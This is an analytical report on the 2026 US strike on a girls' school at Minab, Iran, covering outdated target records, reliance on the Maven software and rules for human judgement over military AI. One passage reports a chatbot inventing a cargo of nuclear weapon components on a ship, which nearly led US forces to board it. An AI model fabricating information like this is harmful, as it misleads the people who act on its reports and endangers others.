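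The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in March that he believed Iran had done it, and later that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. The evidence against the first claim is strong. It includes the missiles' type, the timing, and a preliminary military investigation that, officials told several news organisations, had found the United States at fault. Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, reported similar information from Reuters' own sources. A Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that Israel denied any role and that Israeli officials said nobody had cross-checked this target with them.

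### A note outside the target database

The explanation for the wrong label comes mostly from unnamed officials, who say an American analyst noticed changes at the Minab site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the strike's planners never saw the analyst's remarks. The Decoder credits this discovery to the Los Angeles Times, and Torpey credits Bloomberg. They are probably describing the same report, since The Decoder also reports that a spokesperson answered Bloomberg's questions. A letter of 24 July from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) repeats the story but attributes it to public reporting, so the three accounts do not confirm one another.

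The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering information by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was already 10 or 20 years old, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

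A small annual rate of change can make an old list dangerous. Suppose that a share h of listed military sites passes to civilian use each year. The chance that a site has changed after t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

In a hypothetical list of 1,000 records, all ten years old, about 10 would be civilian sites if h is 0.1%, and about 96 if h is 1%. Nobody has published the true rate for Iran. A planner therefore needs to know each record's age so that someone can recheck the older sites.

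The Decoder reports that reviewers examined the Minab building several times without updating the database. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. Old imagery is an incomplete explanation, because an image from 2019 should have shown the walls that were there by 2017.

Perhaps the reported age was wrong, or the military's image was less clear than the commercial ones. The reviewers may also have seen the walls without understanding what they meant. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle and say that reviewers who did not compare old and new photographs had little reason for doubt. This is more plausible for a new wall than for a football pitch and a playground. The label "naval facility" could have led reviewers to interpret whatever they saw as part of one, but none of them has given a public account.

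### More than 1,000 targets in a day

The first day's strikes hit more than 1,000 targets, a pace that Bloomberg's sources said reduced the time available to confirm each one. The pace can explain a missed check in the last days before the war, but not why the label stayed wrong for years. Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists" of targets, and Albergotti reports that the compound had probably been on one for a long time. Reviewers would normally confirm that each target was still legitimate in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could have requested a software comparison of satellite images from different dates, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

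US military doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable, though, for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but no public evidence shows whether that review included vetting. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to reverify old intelligence. If they are right, the main problem was not planners' ignorance of the risk.

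Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had been neglected and had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. As early as 2017, targeting jobs were hard to fill.

The military had also cut the staff who worked to prevent civilian harm. Torpey reports that these teams shrank by roughly 90% across the Defense Department, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. If checking a site takes an hour, a team of ten could check 1,000 sites in two and a half working weeks, while one person would need 25. Even a full team might not have examined every target, but anyone assigned to look for schools could have found this one in minutes with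 an internet search.

### Whether Maven contributed

In March 2026 Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the Minab strike on the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people can. A closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search might have revealed the school.

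In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review gave Bloomberg a longer explanation, which Torpey summarises. They cited bad intelligence and outdated imagery, but also said that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven. The Minab site was entered into the software with other candidates, and the software recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey reports that it is unclear why.

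These explanations are largely compatible. People and an old database produced the wrong label, and reliance on Maven may help explain why nobody corrected it. Users who took the lack of a warning as a sign that a record was accurate made an error of omission, the form of automation bias that training did not reduce in Skitka's experiment.

The accounts conflict over what would have happened without Maven. Reviewers had already approved the building several times, so planners working by hand might have bombed it too. But slower planning would probably have meant fewer targets on the first day and more time for each. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, cites Reuters for the claim that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. Since Maven was also used in nearly every strike that hit the right target, its use in the Minab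 strike is not evidence that it caused the mistake.

The officials who spoke in September are probably better informed than the sources from March, because they had taken part in the review and more evidence was available by then. But they are unnamed, and their account is known only through reporters. Military officials may prefer to share the blame with a contractor. Palantir has an interest in avoiding blame. It told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

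Palantir may be right that Maven worked as specified, as Aegis did in 1988, but the specification may have assumed that the records were current. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and, according to a person familiar with the work, "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review may have missed". The same person said the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check was feasible, but not that Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier.

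An automated search of maps and websites could help analysts choose which listed sites to re-examine. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 sites listed as military have become civilian. The search flags 8 of them, along with 99 of the 990 real military sites, perhaps because many bases have a clinic or mosque nearby. Analysts then have 107 sites to examine instead of 1,000 and can spend much longer on each. But the search misses two civilian sites, and planners might trust those records more than before because the software did not flag them. The search would also work less well in places with few public listings.

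Software can also add false information. Torpey mentions another case, reported the same week, in which an analyst for US special operations forces used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship. American forces nearly boarded the ship. An automated check on targets is safer if it shows the analyst the map entry or photograph that led it to flag a target, so the analyst can verify the result without relying on the model's summary.

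Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. Lewis's account seems to explain the Minab strike better than blaming the software or the analysts alone. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that Maven and similar systems serve mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. If so, a contractor could meet every requirement for such a system without building a way to detect schools.

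### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. That month, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, saying the investigation is still under way. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for months. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it.

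Outside bodies have reached conclusions about the attack without those findings. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that US forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the mission's finding about what planners knew is harder to test while the Pentagon keeps its evidence secret.

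The Pentagon's report could show whether anyone carried out the optional vetting and what happened to the warnings that CNN's sources described. Resolving the dispute over Maven would require more specific evidence, such as whether the screen displayed the date of the Minab record and whether any user opened the intelligence behind the recommendation. If the date was on the screen, the case resembles the Vincennes, where the correct altitude was available but the people making the decision did not look at it. If it was not, users had less chance to catch the mistake, and the software's design explains more of the failure.

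## Rules requiring human judgement and the case for and against them, 2012 to 2026

People selected the school at Minab as a target, and people decided to fire in most of the earlier shootdowns. Requiring a person to make the decision would not have prevented those attacks. Yet nearly every rule governments have adopted or proposed since 2012 relies on human judgement in some form. The rules cover different decisions, and few specify what the person must know or how much time the person must have.

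### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted it, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that its first major update came in January 2023. Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon's news service, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the update did not change the core of the policy.

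That core requires a weapon's design to leave the people in charge of it "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though people sometimes read it that way. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon may build such a weapon if three senior officials approve it before formal development and three approve it again before it enters service. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

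A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected, does not need the review. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a class, such as every tank of a certain model.

Several of the directive's requirements concern bad inputs. Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts. They must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in it using new data, as Maven's contractors had to do in Ukraine. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area must stop or get further input from its operator. The display must give "transparent feedback on system status". Before an autonomous weapon enters service, reviewers must verify that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, use and "data inputs".

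The directive was in force when the USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy jets in 2024. The watch team did not know that the ship's IFF had failed, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's requirement for transparent feedback on system status, so a good design rule evidently does not ensure compliance at sea.

The directive's glossary defines minor terms such as "operating state" but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clarify the phrase, and the Arms Control Association noted the same omission. The United States had defended the flexible wording at the United Nations in 2018, arguing that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. This is reasonable because a gun that shoots down rockets needs less supervision than a drone that searches for vehicles near a town. But because the directive sets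 no minimum, an officer who approves an attack in five seconds has arguably exercised an appropriate level of judgement. The directive also requires designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without giving a figure.

The Pentagon's rule does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out. It also covers only weapons, which seems to exclude decision-support software such as Maven. *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026 by the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that the Pentagon reads its definition too narrowly, because officials think of the drone or missile even though the software that commands it may make the lethal choice.

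CSIS would extend the directive's definition to any software that selects and engages targets without further human action. Maven, as the Pentagon describes it, would still fall outside the definition because a commander approves each strike. But CSIS also writes that the directive would then cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which would include Maven. This difference determines whether the directive would cover cases like Minab, where the software recommended a target and people accepted it.

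### The update ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon could have updated the directive without announcing it, because the law requires it to notify Congress of changes but not to publish them.

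NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be robust and controllable, but it does not require a person to approve an attack. It defines robustness, which is close to the opposite of brittleness, as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is very demanding because nobody can test every condition that designers did not intend. The memorandum also sets no threshold for meeting it. Controllability means that people can monitor what a system does and correct it.

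The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drones and robots should begin operating by October 2027. The number of staff who oversee responsible use has not kept pace. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the oversight office had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

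### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verification, and it covers only the final decision. A government could automate its whole warning system and still comply, and so could a leader who approved a launch within seconds of a false alarm. The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 all arose in warning systems, which the statement does not cover.

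American policy had gone further in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. The word "informing" covers officers in Petrov's position, who judge a warning before any leader hears of it.

Congress has been more cautious. A bill introduced in 2023 would have barred spending on any nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control, but it did not pass. In the annual defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". This principle applies more clearly to carrying out an order than to the information the president uses in deciding to give it.

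NSPM-11 may have weakened the requirement for human judgement in nuclear warning. It rescinds Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, along with "associated guidance". A framework issued with that memorandum had banned using AI to remove humans from informing or executing nuclear decisions. Another policy, or the classified annex that NSPM-11 calls for, may preserve the ban.

### The UN talks and the 2026 review conference

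Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. Drafts from the treaty's expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase about as flexible as the American wording.

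The convention's review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, describes in detail how the wording of the text changed over five days. A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the main provisions were in square brackets, which meant that states had not agreed on them.

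In the final hours, the supporters of a treaty made several concessions. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. Both were gone by half past three, and the states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

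The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the result should be binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia. For now, the decision does not require anyone to check a target or have a person approve an attack.

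Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty must pursue it outside the convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines that way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. If they also refused to join a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not bind some of the countries most likely to build them, though it might still influence what other countries buy.

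### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disagreed over who should set limits on military AI. Anthropic permitted most military uses of its models but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a January memorandum on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts.

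Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence and did not oppose them in principle, but he said current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

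The Pentagon replied that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Hegseth then moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged this in court.

NSPM-11 later put much of the government's position into policy. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or "prevent use of" an AI system that the armed forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not explicitly mention usage limits, but a contract term that forbids a use could well count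 as preventing it.

The government has a good argument about authority, because commanders cannot plan around a supplier that might withdraw a tool during a war, and voters can remove a government but have no such power over a company's executives. Anthropic's argument was about reliability. The "any lawful use" standard does not address it, because a lawful use can still depend on a model that fails in unfamiliar conditions. The directive's testing rules address it better, if the Pentagon applies them.

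Anthropic's exclusion applied only to weapons with no human in the loop, a narrower scope than the publicity suggested. It would not have covered a system that recommends targets to an officer who approves each one in seconds, or the use of Maven before the Minab strike.

### A person's approval for each attack

Many campaigners for a treaty want a person to approve every attack. Human Rights Watch calls human judgement essential to comply with the laws of war. Their argument about bad inputs is that software works within the conditions its designers assumed and cannot tell when those assumptions have failed. A person can look at a target and realise it is a church, as the F-15E crew did over Serbia in 1999.

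The best objection is that a person can notice only what the available evidence shows. That crew had a live picture of the target, but an officer who sees only a symbol or a database label has nothing to compare it with. The experiments on automation bias also suggest that many people would accept a wrong recommendation even with better evidence on the same screen. The rule can then do harm, because an approval makes an unchecked target look checked and leaves the approving officer to take the blame.

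Supporters can fairly reply that this is a reason to give people more time and evidence, not to remove them. But the rule then has to limit the pace of a campaign. If a proper check takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. A military that wants to strike 1,000 targets in a day must employ that many people, start checking much earlier, or strike fewer targets.

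### Limits on place, time and target type

Another view is that people should exercise control before they activate a weapon. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. It proposed limits on other autonomous weapons, covering the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present. Directive 3000.09's rule about completing attacks within the intended time and area is a weaker version of these limits.

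Such limits reduce the number of mistakes a weapon can make. Maven at one time produced ten false detections per square kilometre. At that rate, a weapon would find about 1,000 false targets in a search area of 100 square kilometres and about 20 in an area of two. The error rate is the same in both areas, but a person could inspect the smaller one beforehand.

These limits also depend on assumptions that can be wrong. An area with no civilians last month may have some today. A limit on target type is especially weak, because the system's own classification decides whether a target is permitted. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 was allowed to fire at anti-radiation missiles, and the computer had classified the aircraft as one. Limits on place and time would not have relied on that classification. A no-fire sector along the route to the air base might have saved the Tornado,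 but it would also have let through any real missile that came that way.

### Defences that must act faster than people

Some attacks leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. Suppose a missile appears 20 km from a ship, flies at 800 metres a second, and can be stopped only if the ship fires while the missile is more than 8 km away. The missile covers the 12 km to that point in 15 seconds. If the ship's system needs six seconds to track it and prepare a shot, an officer has nine seconds to decide. If ten missiles arrive together and the officer must approve each shot, the officer has less than a second for each.

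The directive does not require senior review for systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people. The testing and training rules still apply to them.

Hegseth has extended the concern about delay to counter-drone weapons, telling officials in a November 2026 memorandum to record any delay or denial of a request to use them as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes him as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection. CSIS makes a similar argument about autonomous systems in general, that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from using them in Ukraine.

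They are right that waiting can do harm. But a record of delays doesn't count mistaken shots, so an official who relies on it will tend to conclude that approvals are too slow. In 2003, Patriot's speed helped it to stop nine Iraqi missiles, and the same automation contributed to the deaths of three friendly airmen. The directive's exemption would probably have covered Patriot, one of the best-documented cases of brittleness.

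The argument from speed also applies to fewer attacks than its supporters sometimes imply. A building on a target list does not move, so spending an hour checking it rarely harms the attacker as much as a missile hitting a ship would.

### Machine checks and checks afterwards

Software might catch some errors that hurried reviewers miss. NSPM-11 presents AI partly as a way to "minimize harm to civilians". A program can check every record on a target list equally thoroughly against recent maps and images. Palantir added features of this kind to Maven after the Minab strike.

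The value of a machine check depends on how independent it is of what it checks. If the program draws on the same old database as the planners, it will confirm their mistake. Users may also read too much into the absence of a flag, as some at Central Command reportedly did with Maven. A flag is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to remove the target from the list. The directive requires that the relevant personnel be able to audit the data sources, but it doesn't require anyone to do so before an attack.

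Larry Lewis, the former US adviser on reducing civilian harm, argues that checking results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Both make mistakes, and a military that compares what it hit with what it meant to hit can find the cause and correct it before the next attack. Israeli crews found the Patriot's clock error in 1991 by recording how their systems performed, and a rule requiring human approval would not have revealed it.

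Lewis's check comes too late for the first victims, and in a nuclear war there might be no chance to use what it revealed. It can lead to the wrong correction, such as the standby rule for Patriot launchers in 2003. It also depends on a military being willing to look for its own mistakes, and the Pentagon has still not released its Minab investigation.

### What each rule would have required

The rules treat the outdated record at Minab, which planners had days or more to check, differently from the failed IFF on the Gettysburg, though both were bad input.

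| Rule | At Minab | On the Gettysburg | Would approval in seconds satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive 3000.09 | Probably no check of the record, since people chose the target | A display showing the state of the equipment | Apparently, since it sets no minimum time |
| Anthropic's exclusion | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
| A person approves each attack | An approval | An approval | Yes, unless the rule also requires time and evidence |
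| Limits on place, time and type | Confirmation that no civilians were in the area | A no-fire zone where jets approach the carrier | No, because people must set the limits beforehand |
| Exemption for fast defences | Does not apply to a planned strike | An operator able to stop the system | Yes, although it requires no approval |
| Machine checks | A comparison with current maps and images | An automatic warning that the IFF had failed | Not if someone must first resolve the warning |
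| Checks afterwards | A review before more strikes from the same list | A review before firing at the next aircraft | No, because the check follows the attack |

The laws of war are older than any of these rules and stricter about Minab than most of them. They require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify a target, and what is feasible depends on the time available. A ship's crew might have only a few seconds to respond to an incoming missile. The building at Minab had been on a list for years, so checking a current map was feasible, and an approval given in seconds would be hard to defend.
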